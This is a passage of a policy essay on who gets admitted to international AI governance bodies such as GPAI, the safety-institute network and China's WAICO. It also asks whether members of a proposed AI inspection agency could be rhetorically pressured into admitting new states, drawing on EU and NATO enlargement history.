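|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI | Responsible AI, consistent with human rights and democratic values | Countries that meet three conditions, if all members agree | 14 countries and the EU (2020) | 46 countries and the EU (2026) |
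| AI summits | At first, managing the risks of the most advanced AI; later a wider agenda | Governments the host invites | 28 countries and the EU signed (2023) | 61 countries signed (2025) |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Shared science and testing of advanced AI | Government-backed institutes and offices | 9 countries and the EU (2024) | The same ten (December 2025) |
| UN scientific panel | Evidence for policymakers | Experts from all five UN regions | 40 people | 40 people (2026) |
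| UN Global Dialogue | Discussion of AI governance | Every UN member state | 193 countries (2026) | Next session in May 2027 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Cooperation on AI and its global governance | Any country that signs and ratifies, according to China's invitation | 29 countries (July 2026) | 38 countries (November 2026) |

### How the Global Partnership chose its members

The United States was at first reluctant to join GPAI. White House officials feared that it would damage American technology firms, according to The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020), and France's digital affairs minister, Cédric O, warned that staying out would help China. By May 2020 the United States was the only G7 country that had not joined. It then did so, and Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, said that shared democratic principles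 would counter China's record of "twisting technology", as The Public's Radio's *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* reports. The White House promoted a Wall Street Journal opinion piece, *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), which promised to launch GPAI "together with other democratic countries".

The US government had been reluctant and then changed its position, but the recorded arguments were about rivalry with China, and nobody seems to have accused it of betraying its values. The language about democracy also served to set an outsider apart.

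Fourteen countries and the EU founded the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). In their *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), published by the UK government, they promised to support AI consistent with human rights, fundamental freedoms and "our shared democratic values". They took their principles from a 2019 recommendation of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies.

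They then had to decide who else shared those values. In March 2021 GPAI's steering committee approved a standard letter for applicants and a list of ratings to check it against. GPAI's *Membership and Observers* (2021) contains both. GPAI used the letter to ask applicants why they wanted to join, how they were promoting responsible AI, and what rules they had on digital surveillance, online content and privacy. It also asked about research budgets, patents and advanced degrees. Three of the eleven suggested ratings measure freedom or democracy in general, including the Freedom House score that Schimmelfennig used to study the EU's choice of candidates. If GPAI's early recruits were mostly democracies, this was partly the result of deliberate selection.

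The committee set no minimum score, however. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), members weighed an applicant's values, its record on responsible AI and the expertise available in its region. They were also supposed to seek experts from as many regions as possible. By a two-thirds vote, members could admit a country or expel one that had not kept its commitments. Neither NATO nor the EU has the power to expel a member.

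GPAI's guide for applicants described membership as "open to all countries, including emerging and developing countries". An excluded country could have quoted that sentence in its favor, but the membership criteria gave members plenty of defensible reasons to refuse an applicant. NATO officials wanted the same freedom to refuse when they avoided a fixed checklist in 1995.

### India's campaign and the merger

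India, which hosted GPAI's December 2023 summit in New Delhi, wanted to bring in more countries from the Global South. In GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration*, members committed to a diverse membership "with a particular focus on low and middle-income countries". According to Deccan Herald's *GPAI adopts New Delhi declaration on artificial intelligence*, all 29 members endorsed the declaration and agreed to include countries from the Global South. Senegal also joined the steering committee, although GPAI's rules already reserved one of the committee's six government seats for an emerging or developing country.

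This is the clearest appeal to inclusiveness in GPAI's history, but it came from an existing member, and nobody is known to have resisted it. It was also limited, since the declaration tied diversity to "our shared values". Outlook India described the aim as admitting other "like-minded" countries and noted that China was not a member.

GPAI soon had a more urgent problem, because talks on renewing the arrangement under which the OECD hosted its secretariat had failed in 2023. A working group that began with 18 members met five times in early 2024 and offered a choice between leaving the OECD and merging with its AI work. The members chose to merge. GPAI's concept note on the merger (2024) placed all OECD and GPAI countries "on an equal footing", with no distinction between them in discussions or decisions. The drafters added clarifications on equal footing and control of the budget at the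 request of one member, which the note does not name.

Equal footing mattered most to the six GPAI countries outside the OECD (Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore), because the new partnership would operate under the OECD's rules of procedure. They obtained equal membership, whereas the EU's eastern candidates accepted discriminatory terms. They had a strong argument, since GPAI had just promised to become more diverse. But they were already members, and India held the chair, so they also had bargaining power that an outside candidate would lack. Minutes of the working group might show whether the argument or the bargaining power mattered more.

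The merger raised membership to 44 countries and the EU. Every newcomer already belonged to the OECD. In GPAI's New Delhi declaration (2024), ministers called on countries to join "regardless of their current membership status in the GPAI or OECD". The OECD (2024) also said the partnership aimed to welcome developing and emerging economies committed to its principles.

The same agreement made admission harder. GPAI's earlier rules had required a two-thirds vote, but the merged partnership decides by consensus. GPAI now resembles the EU in that it publicly invites outsiders to join but lets a single reluctant member block them. Entrapment would matter more under this rule, since a candidate could no longer gain admission by persuading only two-thirds of the members.

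### Malta and Saudi Arabia

The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists the current conditions: a candidate must adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI, show that it promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate knowledgeable experts. Only two countries, Malta and Saudi Arabia, have joined since the merger, both in February 2026. Malta's government announced the country's acceptance in *Malta joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026).

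Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy that Freedom House rates "not free". In December 2024, GPAI's Belgrade declaration (2024) reaffirmed members' commitment to individual liberty, democracy and the rule of law. Fourteen months later, the co-chairs' summary of GPAI's council meeting (2026) welcomed the two newcomers and supported further expansion "on the basis of shared values", without mentioning democracy. The three conditions allow a non-democracy to join because they require a government to endorse principles and act on them in its AI policy, whereas the Copenhagen criteria require democratic institutions.

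Saudi Arabia presented its membership as useful. Abdullah Alghamdi, who heads the country's data and AI authority, pointed out that Saudi Arabia ranked third in the world for contributions to the OECD's collection of AI policies, with more than 60. Joining would also extend AI risk monitoring to the Middle East, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership* (2026). Alghamdi made these points after the admission, so members may have heard different arguments beforehand. Still, there is no sign that Saudi Arabia accused GPAI of hypocrisy or that any member wanted to keep it out. If anything, a member could have used GPAI's democratic language to argue against admission.

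The pledge to focus on low and middle-income countries has had little visible effect. Malta and Saudi Arabia are high-income countries, and Senegal is still the only African member. Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus and Romania are not members, although they are democracies and the EU was a founding member. Some or all of the absent countries may never have applied. Pluemper, Schneider and Troeger had to correct for the same problem when they studied who joined the EU.

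GPAI's procedure makes refusals hard to see. A country first expresses interest by email, and GPAI may invite it to fill in the application form only after a preliminary examination. Members could therefore discourage a candidate without voting on it. The 2022 rules allowed unsuccessful applicants to reapply, but apparently no government has publicly complained of a refusal.

GPAI has gained 32 members since 2020, half of them through the merger. None of this growth is evidence of entrapment, because nobody has identified an existing member that wanted to refuse a candidate but gave way when the candidate quoted GPAI's own words. The low burden of admission, the wish for a wider reach and the failed hosting talks could explain all of the growth.

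### The summits and the safety institutes

The summits on AI safety never had a membership. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and 28 countries, including China, signed its declaration along with the EU. They promised to work together "in an inclusive manner", but the British government had chosen the guests. It invited China for its AI capability, regardless of its values. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, defended the invitation by arguing that a serious AI strategy had to involve the leading AI powers.

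That reasoning suited the Bletchley summit, which concentrated on extreme risks and left the sharing of benefits largely to other forums. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes Bletchley as unique in taking seriously the possibility that companies would build artificial general intelligence, which many experts thought could threaten humanity.

Technical cooperation soon moved to a smaller group. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* traces the network of AI safety institutes to Bletchley. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China, which had signed the Bletchley declaration a year earlier, was not a member. It could have argued that those who had promised to work inclusively on safety should not test advanced systems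 without it, but it is not known to have sought entry on those grounds.

Two of the institutes and the network have since dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A candidate appealing to a shared commitment to safety now has less to quote, although there is no evidence that members changed the names for this reason.

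At the Paris summit in February 2025, 61 countries, including China and India, signed a statement calling for AI that was "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The United States and Britain refused to sign, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. The statement would not have admitted any new members to an organization, so their refusal was not a veto. Britain had hosted the Bletchley summit fifteen months earlier, but the fear of looking inconsistent did not make it sign.

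### Complaints from outside and the UN's answer

Outsiders have criticised the selective bodies. In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, China published a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI. In 2024 the African Union adopted an AI strategy that sought a stronger African voice in global governance. That September a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, while only seven countries took part in all of them.

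In these complaints, the critics used the language of inclusion against existing clubs, as Havel had in 1991, but unlike him they mostly did not ask to join. They wanted help in building their own AI and a forum that included every country. A club's members can sympathise with both requests without admitting anyone.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought all 193 member states together in Geneva in July 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its first report there. The panel's 40 members come from all five UN regions and have a three-year mandate. The Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more session.

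The question of entrapment doesn't arise for either body. Every UN member already belongs to the Dialogue, so no state can refuse another a place. Including everyone also had few drawbacks, because the Dialogue only discusses policy and the panel's co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations. The United States was unenthusiastic and could simply send an official from the White House science office.

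The preparations for Geneva suggest why so few governments have tried to join the smaller bodies. There were more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups ranked safety first. The scientific panel reported that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. Joining GPAI or the safety institutes would not change those shares, so a government that mainly wants computing power has little reason to seek membership.

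### China's open invitation

China also responded to exclusion by founding its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 as part of an effort to make AI governance "open, inclusive and equitable", according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said any willing government could join.

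In June 2026, while the G7 was meeting in France without China, Foreign Minister Wang Yi repeated the invitation to all countries, Quartz (2026) reported. The G7 leaders were discussing whether to limit access to American models to "trusted partners", according to The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026). Wang was recruiting for a Chinese-led body, not asking the G7 to admit China.

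Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO's aim as developing AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" for all humanity, and this description does not mention democracy. Pakistan presented its signature as support for cooperation across the Global South and for closing the global AI divide, according to Geo News' *Pakistan joins global AI cooperation body as founding member* (2026). Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

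China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily. Three days later, Xinhua reported that China was the first country to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members. The foreign ministry again invited others to join and said that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation with the Global South.

WAICO's growth is no better evidence of entrapment than GPAI's, because China, its leading member, wants as many countries as possible to join. Only a candidate that China preferred to keep out, such as Taiwan, would test the open invitation. Even this invitation would let China refuse, on the grounds that it does not regard Taiwan as a country.

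The United States has built a group with a narrower purpose, Pax Silica, which began in December 2025 and aims to secure the supply of computer chips, AI and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues report that ten new partners joined in June 2026, including Germany and the EU, bringing the total to 24 signatories. Taiwan endorsed its principles in a separate joint statement.

Many governments see no need to choose between these groups. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Brazil and Serbia among WAICO's founders, and both also belong to GPAI. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in late June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. A country courted by two rival groups can ask what each offers, whereas Poland in the 1990s had no comparable alternative to the EU and NATO, so it had to make it embarrassing for them to refuse.

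## Could an AI agency be bound by its own words?

Existing AI bodies require so little of their members that nobody has had to shame a government into admitting a newcomer. An AI agency that could inspect data centres or stop a company from training a model would require much more, but governments have not founded one. The only evidence of whom it would admit comes from proposals and political statements, and any forecast of how its members would treat candidates is an inference from the European cases.

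### Who would belong

The closest match to an agency open to any state that accepts inspection is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This American nonprofit wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban the largest training runs, track AI chips and send inspectors into data centres. They want the coalition to take in as many countries as possible over time, since "for a halt to be effective, it must extend to all countries". Only members could run large clusters of AI chips, and other states would lose access to them "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth".

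States that joined would gain little control. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy, order special inspections and amend the treaty. It could later add states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development", so a state could not earn a seat just by obeying the rules. The technical staff would report everything they learned to the United States and China. The Council would decide which other members could join its debates and see the sensitive information needed for them.

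*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought, starts instead from a coalition of democracies. It sets out a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people. The project is modeled on Intelsat, the international consortium that built a satellite network. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries essential to making chips: Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them.

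The project's stated aim is "to develop advanced AI for the benefit of all humanity", and China could join by investing. But a two-thirds vote could exclude a state "despite their stated willingness to offer necessary investment and abide by the rules". Forethought concedes that the project's founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any international control.

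Both designs divide states into tiers:

| | US–China agreement | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Inner tier | The United States and China, perhaps joined by others with leverage | Nine founders, with more than half the shares in American hands |
| Outer tier | Other members, which may run AI chips under supervision | Countries that buy shares, which may vote and buy the best chips |
| Outside, but compliant | Separate arrangements, such as one for Taiwan | Cheap access to some models and a share of the profits |
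| Outside and defiant | Sanctions and, as a last resort, military action | No trade in AI or its products |

Politicians have been vaguer about membership. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from about twenty countries asked UN member states to explore creating an institution "able to set standards" and "enable verification". Their text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaves open who would belong, although addressing it to all UN members suggests a broad body. Even a UN agency might start with two states. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a proposal by the scholar Robinson for a UN-convened agency that the United States and China would begin negotiating immediately and establish by 2028.

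OpenAI has described global AI governance in two ways. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, backed a global body in May 2026 that would be led by the United States and include China as a member. Two months later, Lehane wrote of "a democratic vision for AI" and an American-led global framework in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026). An agency could have democratic founders and still admit China, but its members could not then treat democracy as a condition of joining.

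### The European conditions applied to AI

The standard for joining an inspection agency could be much clearer than the Copenhagen criteria. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would be illegal, and one above 10²² would need approval. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors can check compliance with these limits, and most countries would probably pass on the first day because they have no large data centres. Poland needed years of reform before it was ready for the EU, which gave reluctant members time. Reluctant members of an inspection agency would find it hard to justify a similar delay for Kenya, which would not need years of reform to refrain from training a giant model.

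No comparable test exists for a seat on the Executive Council. Kenya cannot gain leverage over AI development by following the rules, so members could refuse it a seat without contradicting anything they had published. Scher and colleagues chose to "not take a preemptive stand on which countries would join the Executive Council" and left the membership to negotiation.

The states with the most to share have made the weakest earlier commitments. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India had not signed the September call when the Dutch government published it. The signatories, who include the leaders of Germany and Canada, wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". They also called for every region to have access to scientific expertise and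 trusted evaluation.

An excluded state could quote those words to Germany or Canada, much as Poland quoted the Community's declarations. But a government can share benefits and expertise without giving anyone a vote. Forethought's plan would do this by offering compliant outsiders cheap access to models, much like the Community's offer of association. Company statements bind governments even less, because companies do not vote on treaties. One example is a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote that "everyone on Earth should benefit from this technology", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

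Candidates would also need advocates inside the agency. Poland had Germany, Denmark and Britain, and a Commission willing to write accession into a draft preamble without instructions. The nearest equivalent to the Commission in the US–China draft is the technical body. The Executive Council would appoint its director-general and could recall them, and either council member could veto the body's decisions, so the director-general would have little room to champion outsiders. Each great power might sponsor its own friends, but the other would suspect that the newcomers had come to outvote it, as France suspected of Germany's eastern neighbours.

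Some members would care about disapproval more than others. Canada and the Netherlands probably would care, since they need the same partners on many other issues. The United States and China depend less on each other's good opinion, though both want the support of countries outside the agency. A government that has staked its reputation on an agreement may be easier to embarrass. Stanciuc reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global AI agreement during its G20 presidency. That presidency would give excluded states a good moment to complain.

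### Safety as a reason to admit and to refuse

At a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, warned that individual countries cannot contain the risks of the most advanced AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Scher and colleagues argue that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so leaving out one capable state could defeat the agreement. If members shut out a candidate state, it could therefore accuse them of not believing their own warnings.

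The members could reply that dangerous knowledge must not spread. Under the US–China draft, inspectors would review all the code and data for a large training run before it starts, and what they learn could help another state build the same system. Forethought lists weaker information security among the drawbacks of involving more countries. Scher and colleagues want only a small group of states to produce advanced chips.

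This reply would help reluctant members resist enlargement, as "deepening before widening" did in the EU. It could be more effective, because the EU could deepen and widen at the same time, but a secret is harder to share more widely and keep equally safe.

Shared risk is also a better argument for making every state follow the rules than for giving every state a say in them. Under the US–China draft, members could act against any country that was building superintelligence, whether or not it had joined. They could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, destroy its facilities. A non-member would therefore have much the same duty to stop as a member, without a member's rights.

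A promise of open membership is harder to escape. If a founding treaty admits every state that accepts inspection, members who refuse a compliant state break their own membership norm. But founders can foresee this and leave the promise out.

The existing bodies suggest that founders who stress safety often don't open membership to all states. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) scored the founding texts of fifteen AI bodies and agreements. Each score is the emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness minus the emphasis on rights and safety. The four bodies that screen members by shared values scored between −1.5 and −1, and the four open to all states scored between 0 and +2.

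The formula exaggerates the contrast because it counts openness and safety on opposite sides. In addition, two of the four open cases are Chinese initiatives, and the researchers coded WAICO from its proposed design, before any country had signed its agreement. If the pattern holds for future bodies, though, candidates will find the firmest promises of openness in bodies whose members have the fewest dangerous secrets to share.

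### A larger outer tier and a closed inner one

In an invented example, a candidate asks for full membership, including access to sensitive technical information. An incumbent would lose 20 by admitting it, with 2 from the dilution of its vote and 18 from the risk of a leak. It would lose only 4 in standing by refusing, so it refuses. If the candidate instead asks for a seat without access to the information, the incumbent would lose 2 by consenting and 4 by refusing, so it consents. Shaming would then add members to an outer tier without access to the information, while the inner tier with access stayed closed.

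Giving the candidate an outer seat could make it easier for incumbents to keep it out of the inner tier. They can then say that it already belongs, and they might lose only 1 in standing by refusing it the information. France's proposed confederation failed to divert the eastern candidates in this way, but in the earlier example the step from association to full rights meant a loss of only 3 for the reluctant member, whereas the loss from the second step here is 18.

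The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of the models for the US–China draft, has this structure. It has 191 parties but recognises as nuclear powers only the five that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. Shame is unlikely to explain why the treaty admitted so many states to its outer tier, because the nuclear powers wanted them to join and give up the bomb.

Better technology might make the incumbent willing to admit a country to the inner tier when rhetoric could not. Suppose the 18 is the expected loss from a 2 percent chance of a leak in which the incumbent would lose 900. If engineers found a way to check how a country uses its chips without exposing its code, and this cut the chance of a leak to 0.2 percent, the expected loss would fall to 1.8. The incumbent's total loss from full membership would then be 3.8, slightly less than from refusal, so it would consent.

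Some proposals already try to limit what inspectors see. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, to check for tampering with the remote monitoring. Scher and colleagues hope for tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, but expect inspectors to need physical access at first.

### Strangers, rivals and secrets

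Poland could say that it belonged to Europe, but a candidate for an AI agency that included both the United States and China would have no comparable identity to claim. A sceptic could reasonably doubt that rhetorical entrapment works among states without a shared identity.

Leuffen and colleagues leave open whether rhetorical action can succeed in non-democratic settings. In principle, rhetorical action needs only a standard that members profess and an audience that would think less of them for breaking it. Risse points out in the same debate that even autocrats have to justify their policies to people at home and abroad.

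China's plan for global AI governance offers such a standard. Its principles include respect for sovereignty, development, fairness and open cooperation, according to Guey and colleagues. Suppose China sat on an agency's council and refused Pakistan's request for technical information. Pakistan could quote the plan's promises on development. China could answer that a sovereign state decides for itself whom to share secrets with, or offer training and computing power instead. Pakistan might also prefer not to embarrass a government it depends on. Non-liberal values could probably bind a member to some extent, but these particular values leave it several ways to avoid complying.

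Rivalry is a more serious difficulty than the lack of shared identity. Tanner and colleagues saw the divide between the United States and China widening in the summer of 2026. Each country would judge a candidate partly by which side it was likely to take, and could dismiss the other's charge of hypocrisy as propaganda.

Rivals have built an inspection agency before. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957, while the United States and the Soviet Union were enlarging their arsenals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that it took another thirteen years to agree on the agency's model for inspections. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, reports that in September 2026 Washington was making tentative approaches to Beijing about AI, including a possible hotline. The IAEA shows that rivals can share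 an agency, but it doesn't show that they can shame each other into enlarging one.

Secrecy would weaken the pressure too. Schimmelfennig argued in his original theory, as quoted by Leuffen and colleagues, that "the more public the decision-making process, the stronger the community effect". An agency that handled intelligence would make many decisions in private, and outsiders could not check a refusal that rested on classified evidence.

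Members could keep the evidence secret and still publish the decision. The IAEA, for example, issues detailed reports despite its confidentiality rules. Under the US–China draft, a state that attacked an AI facility would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. Drafters could ask the same of a state that rejected a candidate.

### When absence is costly

A bargaining theorist would expect members to admit a state when its absence would hurt them more than its presence, regardless of past promises. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might take about six months for the nearest Chinese company to catch up. If both countries stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. China's absence would therefore ruin the agreement soonest, and the draft gives only China power equal to that of the United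 States.

Forethought chose some of the founding countries in its design for a similar reason. It notes that countries in the chip supply chain could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them. New Zealand has no such leverage and would be included because of its intelligence ties, so trust also matters in this design.

Adding the cost of absence to the invented example shows where shame could still matter. An incumbent that refuses now loses 4 in standing plus whatever it costs to leave the candidate outside:

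| Cost of the candidate's absence | Seat without sensitive information (costs 2) | Full access (costs 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Consents only because of shame | Refuses |
| 5 | Consents anyway | Refuses |
| 17 | Consents anyway | Consents only because of shame |
| 25 | Consents anyway | Consents anyway |

Shame determines whether a request for full access succeeds only if the loss from the candidate's absence would be between 16 and 20. Even then, the incumbent would rather offer a seat in the outer tier, and the candidate would get more only if it could credibly threaten to stay out. China could make that threat, but most countries could not, especially if staying out came to mean large losses for them.

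*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan by Trager and others for an organisation that would certify states that met its standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This rule would probably bring states into the outer tier quickly and leave newcomers unable to hold out for better terms.

Taiwan's treatment is hard to explain by its own merits. It is a democracy and produces most of the world's AI chips, so both shared values and the harm its absence would do to members favour admitting it. Yet Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, though it could apply later, to make Chinese membership more likely. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept inspections without signing the agreement, as it already does with the IAEA. Bargaining explains Taiwan's exclusion if members would lose more from China's absence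 than from Taiwan's.

### Drafting choices

Founders could make future refusals easier or harder through the wording of the treaty. The effects in this table are inferences from the history of NATO and the EU, since nobody has tested them on an AI agency:

| Choice | More pressure to admit | Less pressure to admit |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To protect and benefit all states | To protect the members |
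| Entry test | Published requirements that inspectors can check | Judgment case by case |
| Tiers | Stated steps from the outer tier to the inner one | A permanent division |
| Assessment | Independent staff report on each candidate | Members assess candidates themselves |
| Refusals | Public, with written reasons | Confidential |
| Timing | A fixed date for reviewing each application | No date |

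A broad security exception could cancel most of the left-hand column. If members may refuse any candidate on security grounds without giving evidence, they all have a respectable excuse. A narrower clause would let them withhold particular information but not membership. This would protect the secrets that make full access so risky, and candidates could still claim membership.

The voting rule determines how many governments a candidate has to win over. In NATO and the EU, one reluctant member can keep a candidate out. Under Forethought's plan, excluding a willing candidate would require two-thirds of the votes. The United States could block any exclusion with its 52 percent, so a candidate with American support would not need to shame any member into admitting it. Without that support, a candidate would need more than a third of the votes, and the other founders together would have only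 15 percent.

If governments expect others to hold them to a strongly worded promise, they may decline to make it, as the Dutch did over Ukraine's association agreement. If the United States and China stayed out of an AI agency for the same reason, the agency would have few large data centres to inspect, even if its rules were open.

Founders could start with a smaller agreement. At the Security Council meeting, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that all countries can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Members might be able to open such an agreement to everyone without sharing many secrets. Candidates could then cite it when negotiating a more demanding one, as the eastern Europeans built on each small concession from the Community.

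At a summit in November 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked governments to develop within a year an AI framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley said there that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Governments that expect to start in the outer tier will probably have their greatest influence over the wording before the text is final, while the founders still want their signatures.
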